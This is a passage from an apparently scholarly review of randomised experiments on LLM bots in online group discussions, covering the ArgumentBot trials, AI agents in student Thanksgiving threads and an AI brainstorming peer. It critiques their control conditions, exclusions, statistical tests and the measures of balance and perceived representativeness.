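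Even a divided list omits arguments that its compilers never thought of. It would help to have a second list from people who had not seen the first, perhaps recruited from groups with less conventional views. Researchers could also sort all the human comments afterwards without any list, though this takes more work. A bot that widens discussion should produce a gain on these measures as well as on the list it was given.

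### Choosing a control condition

A bot that posts missing arguments supplies content, but it also interrupts the discussion, gives people more to read, and shows them that somebody is watching. The conditions in the other groups determine which of these effects a trial can isolate.

| Control condition | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Does adding the bot change what people raise? | Whether the content or the interruption was responsible |
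| An irrelevant message of equal length, at the same times | Does the content matter, beyond the interruption and the extra reading? | Whether a cheaper source of the same content would do |
| A fixed list of arguments at the start | Does it help to follow the chat and choose what is missing? | Whether a person could do this as well |
| A human moderator with the same list | Does an LLM do the job better or worse than a person? | Whether either is better than nothing |

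Córdova and colleagues chose groups without a facilitator as their baseline because most groups have none. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to install a bot, but it can't show why the bot worked.

The irrelevant message needs to be chosen carefully. Interruption is a real drawback. In Parisi and colleagues' five-minute discussions, a summarising LLM wrote 186 words on average, while the three members together wrote 128, and the members sent about one message fewer than they did without it. But a remark about the weather in the middle of a debate on healthcare could disrupt the conversation so much that any sensible bot would seem helpful by comparison. A reminder of how much time remains, padded to the right length, would be fairer.

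People can repeat arguments from a fixed list as easily as they can repeat a bot's. If groups with a bot still raise more arguments than groups with a list, mere exposure to extra content is a less likely explanation. The list has to contain the same number of arguments as the bot will post, because showing all 38 at the start would give the control groups far more help. For bots that manage the discussion without supplying arguments, the equivalent is a single written reminder to share information, which Alsobay and colleagues included as a condition.

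They also compared an LLM with human facilitators, and gave both the same core instructions. The humans' messages averaged 9 words and the LLM's 79, so the groups received different treatments despite the shared instructions. In *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist*, a standard guide to reporting trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to describe both the intervention and the comparison as actually delivered. The human facilitators were also untrained participants, so the comparison can't show how an LLM would perform against a professional. A human moderator also adds a person to the chat, and researchers should leave that person's arguments out of the group's count for the same reason they should leave out a bot's.

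### People and groups missing from the analysis

Random assignment makes the conditions alike at the start, on average. Excluding people because of something they did after assignment can undo this. Suppose 80 of every 100 participants are attentive and mention five arguments each, and the other 20 are inattentive and mention two. The bot doesn't change what anyone writes, so the average is 4.4 with or without it. But it irritates the inattentive participants, and half of them fail an attention check after the chat, while everyone in the control condition passes. If those ten people are excluded, the average in the bot condition is (80 × 5 + 10 × 2) / 90, or about 4.67, and the bot appears to have added about 0.27 arguments per person. Vuk and colleagues gave one of their two attention checks after the discussion, so their trials are open to this bias.

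Excluding groups can also hide a facilitator's benefit. Alsobay et al. and Córdova et al. both dropped groups in which someone sent no messages. If a facilitator gets a silent member to write, that group stays in the analysis, while a similar group without a facilitator is dropped. The remaining control groups are therefore unusually talkative.

Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 of 186 groups, 42 of them because a member never cast a final vote. They had preregistered the exclusion rules, so they couldn't choose whichever exclusions gave the best result. But the facilitator could still influence who stayed long enough to vote.

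In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, 15 groups with a human facilitator failed the inclusion rules, compared with 7 in each of three other conditions. The researchers suggest that this is because the groups with a human facilitator had six people instead of five, so one more person could cause an exclusion. Group size probably explains only part of the gap, because if each person had been as likely to cause an exclusion as in the other conditions, about 9 of the 85 groups with a human facilitator would have failed. The difference between conditions may still be due to chance (p = 0.21).

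Ordinary dropout is also expensive when the group is the unit of analysis. In their second study, Parisi and colleagues wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.19 standard deviations, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% for each of two comparisons. The number of groups they needed was

G = (2.24 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 264

where 2.24 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 gives the 80% chance. They recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups, but discarded a whole group if any member left during a round, and finished with 225. They could then detect only effects of about 0.21 with the same reliability. Losing 15% of groups of three corresponds to about 5% of people leaving. The same rate of leaving would cost 24% of groups of five.

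It is safest to screen people before the discussion and then keep every group in the condition it started in, even if a member has left. A group that loses someone after six minutes still has a count of the arguments it raised. Where exclusions are unavoidable, Hopewell and colleagues ask for the number in each condition, with reasons. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, treats people researchers remove the same as people who drop out. A randomised trial that loses too many people can't receive the Clearinghouse's highest rating.

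### Participants who bring their own chatbot

Someone in a control group can ask ChatGPT for arguments about AI in healthcare and type them into the chat. If many people do this, the control groups are no longer free of AI, and the trial will understate what a bot adds. The trial will overstate the bot's effect if its questions prompt people in the groups with a bot to ask their own chatbots for answers. Those groups would then raise more arguments because a second AI had supplied them, and the researchers would credit those arguments to the members.

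Alsobay and colleagues disabled copying and pasting of the information they gave participants, partly to stop them from having an outside LLM summarise it. This slows cheating, but participants can still retype a question or use a phone. Researchers can also log pasted text and improbably fast typing, and ask participants afterwards, with no effect on their pay, whether they had help. They should report the results of these checks for each condition. Removing only the people they catch would be another exclusion after treatment, and a bot may well change how many people they catch.

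### Testing several outcomes

A trial might test argument counts per person and per group, balance of participation and half a dozen survey questions, for several versions of a bot. If the bot has no effect and a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Naming one main outcome in advance avoids much of the problem, and correcting for multiple tests can deal with the rest.

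Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so it accepts only the one result below 0.0125. Holm's method, which Chakraborty and colleagues used for their simulations, applies the same threshold to the smallest value, then 0.05/3, or about 0.017, to the next. Since 0.020 is above that, the method stops there and also accepts one result. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Alsobay and colleagues used as a check, compares the values in ascending order with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. It accepts everything up to the largest value that is below its threshold, which here means three results. It is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, while the other two methods limit the chance of any false positive.

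### No significant difference does not mean no difference

Researchers often want to show that two conditions are the same, for instance that disclosure does no harm. A p-value above 0.05 can't show this, because a small or noisy trial can produce one even when the true difference is large. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, 26 of 46 groups agreed on the right candidate when the LLM sent private messages, and 26 of 46 did when its messages were public. The observed difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points in either direction. In Vuk and colleagues' second trial, the interval for the effect of adding "AI" to the moderator's label runs from a loss of 0.20 standard deviations in the individual count to a gain of 0.04, so it doesn't rule out a sizeable loss.

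A claim that two bots differ requires a direct comparison between them, even when only one of them beat the control groups. Suppose one bot adds 1.2 arguments and another adds 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.5. Only the first gain is statistically significant. But the difference between the bots is 0.4, also with a standard error of about 0.5 if the conditions are of equal size, and that estimate is far too uncertain to rank them.

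To show that two conditions are practically equal, researchers must set a margin in advance, the largest difference they would ignore, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. The usual method requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin. In Vuk and colleagues' trials, the number of arguments per group had a standard deviation of about 3.3. With that spread and a margin of one argument either way, a trial would need about 187 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that two bots with the same true average are practically equal. That is about 935 people per condition in groups of five.

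## Randomised trials of a bot that raises missing arguments

The most direct evidence on whether an AI can widen a discussion comes from Vuk and colleagues' two trials of "Alex", a bot they call ArgumentBot. They ran the first trial in July 2024 with 1,786 people and the second in December 2024 with 2,611. All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In both trials, groups with the bot mentioned more distinct arguments than groups without it. It is still unclear how many of the extra arguments people took from the bot rather than coming up with on their own.

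### How the trials worked

The argument list came from 66 experts, who answered open-ended questions. Two of the researchers independently sorted the answers into distinct arguments. Of the 38 arguments on the final list, 17 are reasons to use AI, such as lower costs and faster drug development. The other 21 are reasons for caution, such as unclear liability for mistakes and the loss of clinical skills.

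Participants first answered a survey about their knowledge of the topic, their position on it and their attitudes to AI. They then chatted for ten minutes, mostly in groups of five. On-screen instructions asked them to give arguments for or against and to explain their reasons, and they were paid only if they contributed. Even the groups without a bot were therefore strongly encouraged to argue, and they mentioned about 15 of the 38 arguments.

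The bot posted three messages, at two, five and eight minutes. For each one, one of OpenAI's GPT models picked a missing argument at random. The message began "Have you considered", followed by the argument's name and a one-sentence explanation that the researchers had written beforehand, so the model chose only which argument to raise. Using the model for this was a small weakness, because LLMs tend to favour some options when asked to choose at random, whereas an ordinary program would have given each argument an equal chance.

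In July, the researchers used the labels "Alex" and "Alex (Moderator)", and in December they added the two AI labels. Both trials had groups with no bot.

### What happened to the counts

The table gives the average group count in each condition. The last column gives the effect on the individual count in standard deviations, after adjusting for age, sex, education and a few other characteristics.

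| Trial and label | Group count | Gain over no bot | Effect on individual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, no bot | 14.7 | – | – |
| July, "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| July, "Alex" | 16.2 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| December, no bot | 15.4 | – | – |
| December, "Alex (Moderator)" | 17.4 | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| December, "Alex (AI Moderator)" | 16.6 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| December, "Alex (AI Participant)" | 16.4 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
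| December, "Alex" | 16.2 | 0.8 | −0.01 |

Vuk and colleagues report that the group count rose by 8–13%. That range excludes the two December conditions in which the bot was a participant, where the count rose by 5% and 6%.

The individual effects were statistically significant for both labels in July. In December they were significant for both moderator labels but for neither participant label. With all labels combined, the effect was significant in both months, at 0.24 standard deviations in July and 0.11 in December. The researchers' supplementary figures imply that people mentioned roughly five arguments on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the moderator added about 0.8 arguments per person in July and about 0.6 in December. Women mentioned more arguments than men, by 0.18 standard deviations in July and 0.12 in December, so the moderator's effect was nearly twice as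 large as that difference.

The researchers report no significance tests for the group counts, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. Assuming about 105 groups per condition in December, which is probably right, the 95% confidence interval for the moderator's gain is about 1.1 to 2.9 arguments, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for plain "Alex" is about zero to 1.6. The groups without a bot also differed by 0.7 arguments between the two trials, almost as much as plain "Alex" added in December.

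This matters because, in that condition, the group count rose by 0.8 while the individual count did not rise. This can happen if participants overlap less without each raising more arguments. For example, a member who answers the bot's point about drug development instead of agreeing with another member about job losses still mentions the same number of arguments, but the group covers one more. However, the interval for the group's gain reaches zero, so the gain may also be due to chance and is weak evidence of an effect.

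The pattern was reversed in the July moderator groups. Each of the five members mentioned 0.8 more arguments on average, or about four extra mentions per group, but the number of different arguments per group rose by only 1.5. Most of the extra mentions must have been of arguments that someone else in the group also made.

### Could people simply have repeated the bot?

The bot supplied three arguments to each group, and the group counts rose by between 0.8 and 2.0, so people repeating the bot's suggestions could account for the whole gain. The share of suggestions they would have had to repeat differs a good deal between conditions.

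Some of the three arguments the bot suggested would have come up anyway. Suppose a group without a bot raises its 15.4 arguments at a steady pace, and every argument still missing is equally likely to come next. An argument missing after two minutes then has a 35% chance of coming up later, compared with 25% after five minutes and 12% after eight. These add up to about 0.7 arguments, so people would have to mention 2.7 of the three suggestions for repetition alone to produce a gain of 2.0. The 0.7 is probably too high, since arguments still missing late in a chat tend to be ones few people think of. If none of the three would have come up without the bot, people would have to mention 2.0 of them.

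Repetition would explain the December moderator's whole effect only if groups took up between two thirds and nine tenths of the bot's suggestions. For plain "Alex" in December, between a quarter and a half would be enough.

The individual counts are compatible with high take-up but don't establish it. In the December moderator groups, the five people in each group mentioned about 0.6 more arguments each, or about three extra mentions for three suggestions. This could happen if somebody usually answered Alex and nothing else changed, or if people ignored some suggestions and other suggestions prompted new lines of thought.

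Vuk and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and they offer the chat about rare symptoms as an example of the bot stimulating new ideas. Comer asked about unemployment among nurses after the bot's message, but might well have raised job losses without it, because they are an obvious worry. Terry raised them in the other published chat just before a message from the bot.

The supplement charts how many groups in each condition mentioned each of the 38 arguments, but it does not record which arguments the bot raised in which groups, so it does not settle the question. The chat logs would settle it. The researchers have deposited their data and code in an online archive and promise to release them on publication. Vuk and colleagues posted the paper in June 2025, and the University of Zurich's list of Gilardi's publications, which runs into 2026, contains no journal version.

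Researchers could make the comparison with a silent bot, which separates repetition from people's own thinking, on saved chats without running a new trial. They would give the model each chat that had no bot, as it stood at two, five and eight minutes, and record which arguments it picked. Nobody has done this yet, so the trials show that people mention more arguments with the bot present, but not that they come up with more.

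### Scoring errors and exclusions

The two coders agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases and noticed no argument that it kept getting wrong. But with 38 arguments and 100 comments, most arguments can't have appeared more than a few times.

The check was also too small to detect whether errors were more common in chats with the bot, which would bias the comparison. Only about a quarter of the participants were in groups without a bot, so perhaps 25 of the 100 comments came from those groups. With that split, the error rates would have had to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Checking a few hundred comments from each kind of chat would be a much better test.

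The attention check is a smaller concern. It came after the discussion, so the bot could have affected who passed and stayed in the analysis. The researchers don't report exclusions by condition, but this bias could hardly explain the moderator's whole effect. Suppose a fifth of participants were inattentive and mentioned three fewer arguments than everyone else. If the bot had caused all of them to fail the check, and none had failed in the groups without it, the average in the bot's groups would have risen by 0.6 arguments. That is less than the moderator's effect in July and about equal to its effect in December, and the scenario is far more extreme than is plausible. A milder version could still account for a good part of the weaker effects.

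The results are also similar under other statistical models. The effects on individual counts barely changed when Vuk and colleagues accounted for similarities between members of the same group.

### Moderator or participant

The bot worked better when it was presented as a moderator. Among the versions with no AI label, the individual count was higher with "Alex (Moderator)" than with "Alex" by 0.17 standard deviations in July and 0.24 in December, both significant differences. Across the two trials, the average effect was about 0.28 standard deviations for the moderator and 0.08 for plain "Alex", though the interval for plain "Alex" just reaches zero.

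The group counts match this only in December. In July, both versions averaged 16.2. The moderator label apparently led more people to mention the same arguments without widening the range raised in the chat.

The moderator's larger effect may come from authority, since people may feel they ought to answer a moderator, or from colour, since its messages were highlighted in orange and plain Alex's were not. A coloured message is harder to miss in a fast chat. The two AI versions differed in the same way, but there the moderator's advantage was only 0.08 and not significant. This is slight evidence against colour as the whole explanation, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out. Testing plain Alex in orange, or the moderator in ordinary type, would separate the effect of the title from that of the colour. If the moderator's messages simply drew more attention, its larger effect may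 consist mostly of replies to the bot.

### Telling people that the bot is an AI

In December, adding "AI" to the moderator's label lowered the individual count by 0.08 standard deviations, and adding it to the participant's label raised the count by the same amount. Neither change was significant. Vuk and colleagues conclude that disclosure did not significantly alter the bot's effects, which they consider good news for laws that require transparency about the use of AI, such as the European Union's AI Act.

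Both comparisons have a p-value of about 0.57, but this evidently includes a correction for making six comparisons at once. Without the correction, the value would be about 0.20. Such corrections reduce the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. They are not a safeguard when the claim is that there is no difference, because they make that claim easier to support.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, show how to test whether an effect is negligible. They had people divide points in groups of three over ten rounds, and labelled some players as AI although all of them were human. They tested whether these players were treated differently when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person rather than for itself. The researchers decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.20 standard deviations as negligible.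 Their estimate was close to zero, but its 90% confidence interval extended just past that margin, so they left the question open.

With the same margin of 0.20, the versions of the ArgumentBot moderator with and without an AI label would count as equivalent, because the 90% interval for their difference runs from about −0.18 to 0.02. But the moderator's entire effect was only 0.23, so researchers using that margin could call disclosure harmless even if it removed most of the benefit. Half the benefit seems a more sensible margin, and the test would fail with it. In the group counts, the moderator's gain was 2.0 without the label and 1.2 with it, a 40% loss that may be due to chance.

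The best support for Vuk and colleagues' conclusion is the AI label's average effect across both roles, which is zero, give or take 0.09, because the moderator's loss and the participant's gain cancel out. But this average could hide a real difference between the roles. The moderator was ahead of the participant by 0.24 without the label and by only 0.08 with it. Perhaps people treat an AI as an AI whatever its role, so the title of moderator matters less. The evidence for this is borderline, and a trial designed to test it would need many more groups.

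People may also have guessed that Alex was a bot when nothing on screen identified it as one. Alex had a first name, while the other members' pseudonyms were surnames such as Baldwin and Morales. It wrote three times, always beginning with the same words, and never replied to anyone. Vuk and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they thought Alex was a person. If most had already guessed that it was a bot, the AI label gave them little new information, and the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of disclosure than it seems.

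#### Where a label does matter

Godazgar and colleagues ran a bargaining experiment with 2,234 participants. In groups with both AI and human labels, players whom others saw as AI earned about 18% less per round than those seen as human, even in deals that all three players accepted. This does not contradict the ArgumentBot result, because the bargainers had money to withhold and nobody in the healthcare chats had to give Alex anything. But even if people are indifferent to the label in one kind of group, we can't assume they will be in another.

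Labels can also affect whether people are willing to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or highlighting key arguments, with three attributed at random to AI and three to humans. When a human did the task, 47% were willing to take part and 57% expected a good discussion, compared with 40% and 48% when an AI did it. Of those who had rejected at least one of the AI versions outright, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

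Vuk and colleagues contrast this "AI penalty" with their own finding that people's behaviour hardly changed when they met an actual bot. But the German respondents were considering whether to join a discussion and never took part in one, whereas the British participants had already agreed to a paid study and were in the chat when they saw the label. In a voluntary forum, someone put off by AI could decide not to join at all.

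That would affect the range of arguments, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the penalty was largest among people who saw AI as risky. A forum on AI in healthcare that announced an AI moderator might therefore lose the people most likely to bring up misdiagnosis, data misuse or dehumanised care. The bot could then raise some of these arguments, but the remaining participants would not be keen to defend them.

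Attitudes may also be changing quickly. *Perceptions of AI as a Misinformation Moderator* reports two experiments in which 698 people judged a human or an AI moderator correcting false claims in group chats. In the first, people considered the AI less effective than the human when it argued that the claims could do harm. The second, a year later, showed no such gap. A result about disclosure from December 2024 could become outdated just as quickly.

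### Balance of participation

Vuk and colleagues also predicted that the bot would make participation more balanced, but they report no effect in either trial. Their measure could not have shown one. They divided each person's number of comments by their group's average, then compared the average of these ratios between conditions. The ratios in any group always average 1, however evenly people participate.

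A group of five that writes 30 comments averages six each. If everyone writes six, all five ratios are 1. If one person writes 26 and the others write one each, the ratios are 4.33, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17, which also average 1. Both groups get the same score, even though the first is perfectly balanced and one person dominates the second. Excluding some participants or adjusting for age and other characteristics can shift the averages a little, but these shifts are unrelated to balance.

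All six published estimates lie within 0.015 of zero, as one would expect given this flaw. Estimates with standard errors of about 0.06 would normally be more scattered. The researchers' further check, which counted words or parts of words instead of comments, has the same flaw.

Detecting a change in balance requires comparing how much members' contributions vary within each group. In their charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues calculated the variance in the number of messages within each group and found no consistent change when an LLM facilitated. Whether ArgumentBot changes the balance is still unknown, but it would be easy to check using the saved chats.

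### What people felt about the discussion

People rated the discussion as less representative, contrary to the third prediction. This rating averaged three answers, on how well the discussion represented a person's own views, how freely that person could speak, and whether it included the perspectives of marginalised groups. In December, the average fell significantly, by 0.19 standard deviations with each of the two moderators and by 0.15 with the AI participant. With plain "Alex" it fell by 0.07, which is not significant. The July results were in the same direction but weaker, with a fall of 0.11 for the moderator. Because the three answers are averaged, the published results don't show which of them fell.

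People in the December trial also gave lower ratings for whether everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute. These ratings fell by between 0.12 (for the AI participant) and 0.20 (for the moderator). They barely changed in the July trial, and the researchers don't explain why the same bot had such different effects five months apart.

In December, the moderator raised the number of arguments per person by 0.23 standard deviations and lowered people's perceived opportunity to take part by 0.20. These effects can't be weighed directly against each other, because a standard deviation of arguments does not have the same value as a standard deviation of satisfaction. But they are similar in size, and people who feel crowded out may not return to a voluntary forum.

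Vuk and colleagues suggest several explanations. Many participants complained in the final survey that ten minutes was too short. The bot posted on a fixed schedule and chose among the missing arguments regardless of what people were discussing, so its messages could interrupt a conversation. The list contained mainstream ideas, which may have left people with unusual opinions feeling less represented than before. All are plausible, but the time limit applied equally to the groups without a bot, so it matters only if the bot used up time that people wanted for themselves.

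Parisi and colleagues' experiment gives some support to that last idea. Their groups of three sent an average of 15 messages per round without an LLM and roughly 10 to 14 with one. But some of their facilitators posted about once a minute, whereas ArgumentBot posted only three short messages in ten minutes. If ArgumentBot made people feel they had less room, it was probably more because it interrupted them than because of how much it wrote.

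Better timing might help. Xia and colleagues froze the chat for 30 seconds in every three minutes while their AI posted its message, so that it never competed with people who were typing. Another solution is to keep the bot out of the conversation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform at Stanford University that has no moderator character. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, mostly for spoken discussions in small groups. When the platform encourages a quiet member to speak, it can privately suggest one of the arguments the group has discussed least.

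When the bot suggests an argument privately, a group member raises it in their own words and when they choose. This should feel less intrusive, though Gelauff and colleagues describe the design without measuring its effect on the range of arguments. It would also be harder to tell when members are repeating the bot's arguments. Anyone reading the chat can see what ArgumentBot supplied, but private suggestions don't appear there, so researchers would need to keep a record of them.

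### Other topics, settings and models

The researchers chose AI in healthcare because it was topical and because people were likely to be open to unfamiliar arguments. They acknowledge that the bot may have less effect where opinions are entrenched, which persuasive arguments theory also suggests. On a familiar question, a bot might still prompt people to mention more arguments, but they would learn less.

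The topic also complicates the test of disclosure. Nearly half the points on the list favour AI, so an "AI Moderator" would often have been recommending AI. Some participants may have discounted these messages as self-serving, while others may have thought an AI well placed to comment. Neither reaction would arise in a discussion of tax or immigration, where the label could have a larger or smaller effect.

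More than two thirds of the participants had a university degree, and people with more education mentioned more arguments. A less educated group might mention fewer arguments at first and so gain more from a bot, or might be less inclined to use arguments drawn up by experts. The researchers deliberately did not try to balance the sample, reasoning that people who join online discussions select themselves anyway. But volunteers on a paid research site select themselves differently from people who argue about politics on a forum.

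The format was also unusual, with four or five strangers writing at the same time for ten minutes. Most online political discussion takes place over hours or days, and the participants change. In a long thread, people would have time to follow up a suggestion, which might favour the bot, but they would also find it easier to scroll past.

Both trials used models from 2024, and much better ones have appeared since. Xia and colleagues used one of these, DeepSeek-V4, to write new counterarguments from retrieved documents in response to what the group had said. They measured changes in attitude and participants' own ratings but did not count arguments. A newer model in ArgumentBot would probably make fewer mistakes about which arguments a group had missed, but the bot would still pick one of them at random and post the same prepared sentence at the same three moments.

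## Experiments with AI agents as fellow participants

Although it was labeled "AI Participant", ArgumentBot only posted three prepared sentences on a schedule and never answered anyone. In other experiments, AI agents acted more like group members, replying to people, telling stories or offering ideas. Some researchers gave people AI-written text to post under their own names. Researchers in these experiments measured how similar people's posts were, how many ideas or messages people wrote, or whether people with different opinions stayed in the same conversation. None counted distinct arguments, so the results bear only indirectly on the range of arguments.

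### Nine discussions of Thanksgiving

Chakraborty and colleagues ran their experiment over four days in November 2026, with 221 students from a large marketing course at a US university. The students earned extra credit for discussing Thanksgiving memories and traditions under invented names. Each had to post at least one comment, could leave after six minutes, and could return for more six-minute sessions until the experiment ended.

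Three of the nine threads had no AI, three had generic agents with no assigned identity, and three had agents with personas that combined a writing style found among Reddit users with an age group and a gender. Each AI thread had four agents available, and after every two human comments the software picked one of the agents at random and gave it a turn. Agents' comments looked like everyone else's, with no AI label, but the consent form told all the students, including those in threads without AI, that agents might take part.

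In one thread, a student recalled the year the family dog ate the Thanksgiving meal. A generic agent joked that the dog must have thought the food was all for him, and asked whether there was enough left to salvage dinner. The student returned and continued the story.

| | No AI | Generic agents | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Average similarity between human posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
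| Students who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other students, per student | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to agents, per student | – | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Comments per student | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Students who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Students who thought an AI had taken part | 61% | 66% | 64% |

Far fewer students went unanswered in the threads with AI agents because the agents replied to between 67% and 71% of them. Students replied to one another about as often in threads with persona agents as in threads without AI, and less often in threads with generic agents.

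An answer from an agent didn't always leave people feeling heard. Students in the generic threads rated how heard they felt at an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.5 in the threads without AI. The persona threads had the fewest unanswered students, but their average was also 4.5.

Students could not tell whether an agent was present. About 65% of those in the AI threads thought one had taken part, compared with 61% in the threads without AI, a difference of 4 percentage points, plus or minus about 14. Students in the AI threads were hardly more likely to believe they were talking to an AI, so that belief does not explain the difference in similarity. The threads without AI are also an unusual baseline, because most students in them suspected a bot and may have replied to one another less than they would have in an ordinary forum.

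### Could the difference in similarity be chance?

The real comparison is between threads. Each condition has only three, and Chakraborty and colleagues report no p-value for the difference in similarity.

A permutation test suits such small numbers. It measures how often a difference at least as large would appear if the conditions were reassigned among the threads. Six threads can be divided into two sets of three in C(6, 3) = 20 ways. In the clearest possible result, every AI thread has a lower similarity than every thread without AI. One of the 20 divisions gives that result and one gives the reverse, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A comparison of one AI condition with the threads without AI therefore could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test, however large the effect.

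A t-test could find a significant difference, but only by assuming that the similarity of threads is normally distributed. Even then, a difference of 0.10 would be significant only if the standard deviation among threads in the same condition were below about 0.044. Threads could easily vary more than that, because early posts influence later ones. If the first few students write about football, later students will read about football before they write anything.

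Pooling the two kinds of agent gives a better test. There are C(9, 3) = 84 ways to choose three threads out of nine. If the three threads without AI had the three highest similarities, the two-sided p-value would be about 2/84, or 0.024. That would be fairly good evidence if the researchers had planned the comparison in advance. The averages for each condition don't show whether those three threads ranked highest.

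The permutation test is also weakened because it relies on random assignment, which Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe. The platform sent each new arrival to the thread with the fewest people. This probably did little harm, because students couldn't choose their thread and each condition received a similar mix of early and late arrivals. The threads were not fully separate either, since the students were all taking the same course and could have talked about the experiment between visits.

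The similarity scores are also based on only 45 posts per condition, the first 15 of about 50 in each thread. The agents had taken seven turns by the fifteenth human post.

### A wider range or a different mix of posts

Even if the difference is real, it may partly reflect conversations drifting to games, films and other holidays. The agents may also have introduced some of these topics, for instance by mentioning a film that two students then discussed. Chakraborty and colleagues don't separate topics that students introduced from topics that students picked up from an agent.

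The similarity scores may also have fallen because students wrote a larger share of replies. Fresh posts tend to resemble one another because they answer the same opening question, while a reply about a detail in one person's story resembles very little else. Replies made up about a quarter of students' comments without AI and about a third with it, counting replies to both students and agents. If two fresh posts had an average similarity of 0.5, any pair including a reply had 0.3, and the first 15 posts had the same mix as the whole thread, the average would fall from about 0.42 to 0.39. With these invented values, the extra replies explain less than a third of the observed drop. Comparing only the fresh posts in each condition would show how much of the drop the replies actually explain.

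The findings of this experiment may well not carry over to arguments. Everyone has different holiday memories, so almost any follow-up question brings out something new. In a debate on AI in healthcare, a follow-up question might instead bring out more detail about a reason somebody has already given.

### Quick replies and questions

Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that agents help by replying while people are still in the discussion, which keeps people posting, and by asking questions that draw out new material.

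Students who received a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who received one later had mostly left. Only the AI threads had replies that quick. Yet the share of students who posted a second time was almost identical with and without AI, at 56%, 55% and 58%, when it should have been higher in the AI threads if quick replies kept people posting. The number of comments per student hardly differed either. Perhaps too few students received a quick reply to affect the totals, or perhaps those who were still around to receive one would have posted again anyway.

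Posting more may even have led to quick replies, rather than the reverse, because an agent took a turn after every second human comment. Someone who posted twice in a row was certain to trigger a turn, and so was more likely to get a quick reply.

The same rule makes it possible to test with the existing data whether quick replies keep people in a discussion. Whether a student's first comment triggered an agent's turn was nearly random, so researchers could compare students whose first comment triggered a turn with those whose first comment came just after one. If quick replies do keep people in a discussion, the first group should have posted again more often, and the same comparison in the threads without AI should show no difference.

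There is also little evidence on whether agents' questions make human posts more varied. Generic agents asked a question in 68% of their comments and persona agents in 54%, but human posts were about equally varied with both. Persona agents may have encouraged people to contribute by writing in the first person. They used words such as "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for generic agents. Students responded to 31% of the generic agents' comments and 24% of the persona agents', but exchanges between students were more common in the persona threads.

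Persona agents told personal stories about experiences they had never had. Such stories may be fairly harmless in a chat about holidays, but in a discussion of healthcare, an invented story about a misdiagnosis would be false evidence. The story could still increase the number of arguments raised if members responded to it.

### An AI that adds ideas of its own

An agent that competes with people for attention may have the opposite effect. In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) studied 96 students, in 23 groups of up to five, designing digital products for a university course. Each group spent about 15 minutes posting short, anonymous ideas on a shared board. Some groups saw each idea as soon as somebody posted it, while others worked in rounds and saw each round's ideas only when the next began.

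Half the conditions included an AI peer, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o and marked its ideas as AI-generated. It added one idea for every three from the students in the live groups, and two per round in the groups that worked in rounds. Students could build on someone else's idea, but the AI could only post new ones.

In the live groups, students with the AI posted 0.61 standard deviations fewer ideas. Under the researchers' model, there is a 94% probability that the true reduction is between 0.07 and 1.22 standard deviations (the 94% credible interval). In the groups that worked in rounds, the AI had no clear effect on the number of ideas. Ideas in these groups were slightly less original with the AI, by 0.24 standard deviations, but the 94% credible interval for that difference just includes zero.

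La Scala and colleagues attribute the drop in the live groups to production blocking, in which people lose their own train of thought while attending to other people's contributions. They suggest that originality fell because of social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort when they think someone else will do the work. The students may plausibly have expected the AI to do the work, since its ideas scored 0.64 for originality on a scale from 0 to 1, while theirs scored 0.44.

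This crowding out is easy to miss on the board. If people's own output falls by a quarter and the AI adds one idea for every three of theirs, the total stays the same. The students also rated the system as more useful and more enjoyable with the AI than without it.

The experiment has a serious weakness, because each of its four conditions took place in a different classroom. Students who worked live without an AI posted the most ideas, 0.79 standard deviations more than those who worked in rounds without an AI. Both large effects on the number of ideas come from comparisons with that one live classroom. If it was livelier for some other reason, such as its facilitator or the particular groups in it, both effects may be spurious.

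La Scala and colleagues also analysed students individually because they had too few groups to analyse by group. With about four students per group and a correlation of 0.2 between members, the interval for the AI's effect in the live groups should be about 28% wider, enough to include zero. They also counted an idea each time someone posted it, so their count doesn't measure the number of distinct arguments. One student complained that people in the group had written exactly the same thing.

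The AI in the brainstorm could only add ideas, while the agents in the Thanksgiving threads mostly responded to what students had written. Those students posted as much as they did without AI. An agent that responds to people may therefore reduce their contributions less than one that adds ideas. The two tasks differ too much to establish this, but one experiment could easily test it by giving the same model both roles.

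### When agents make up much of the group

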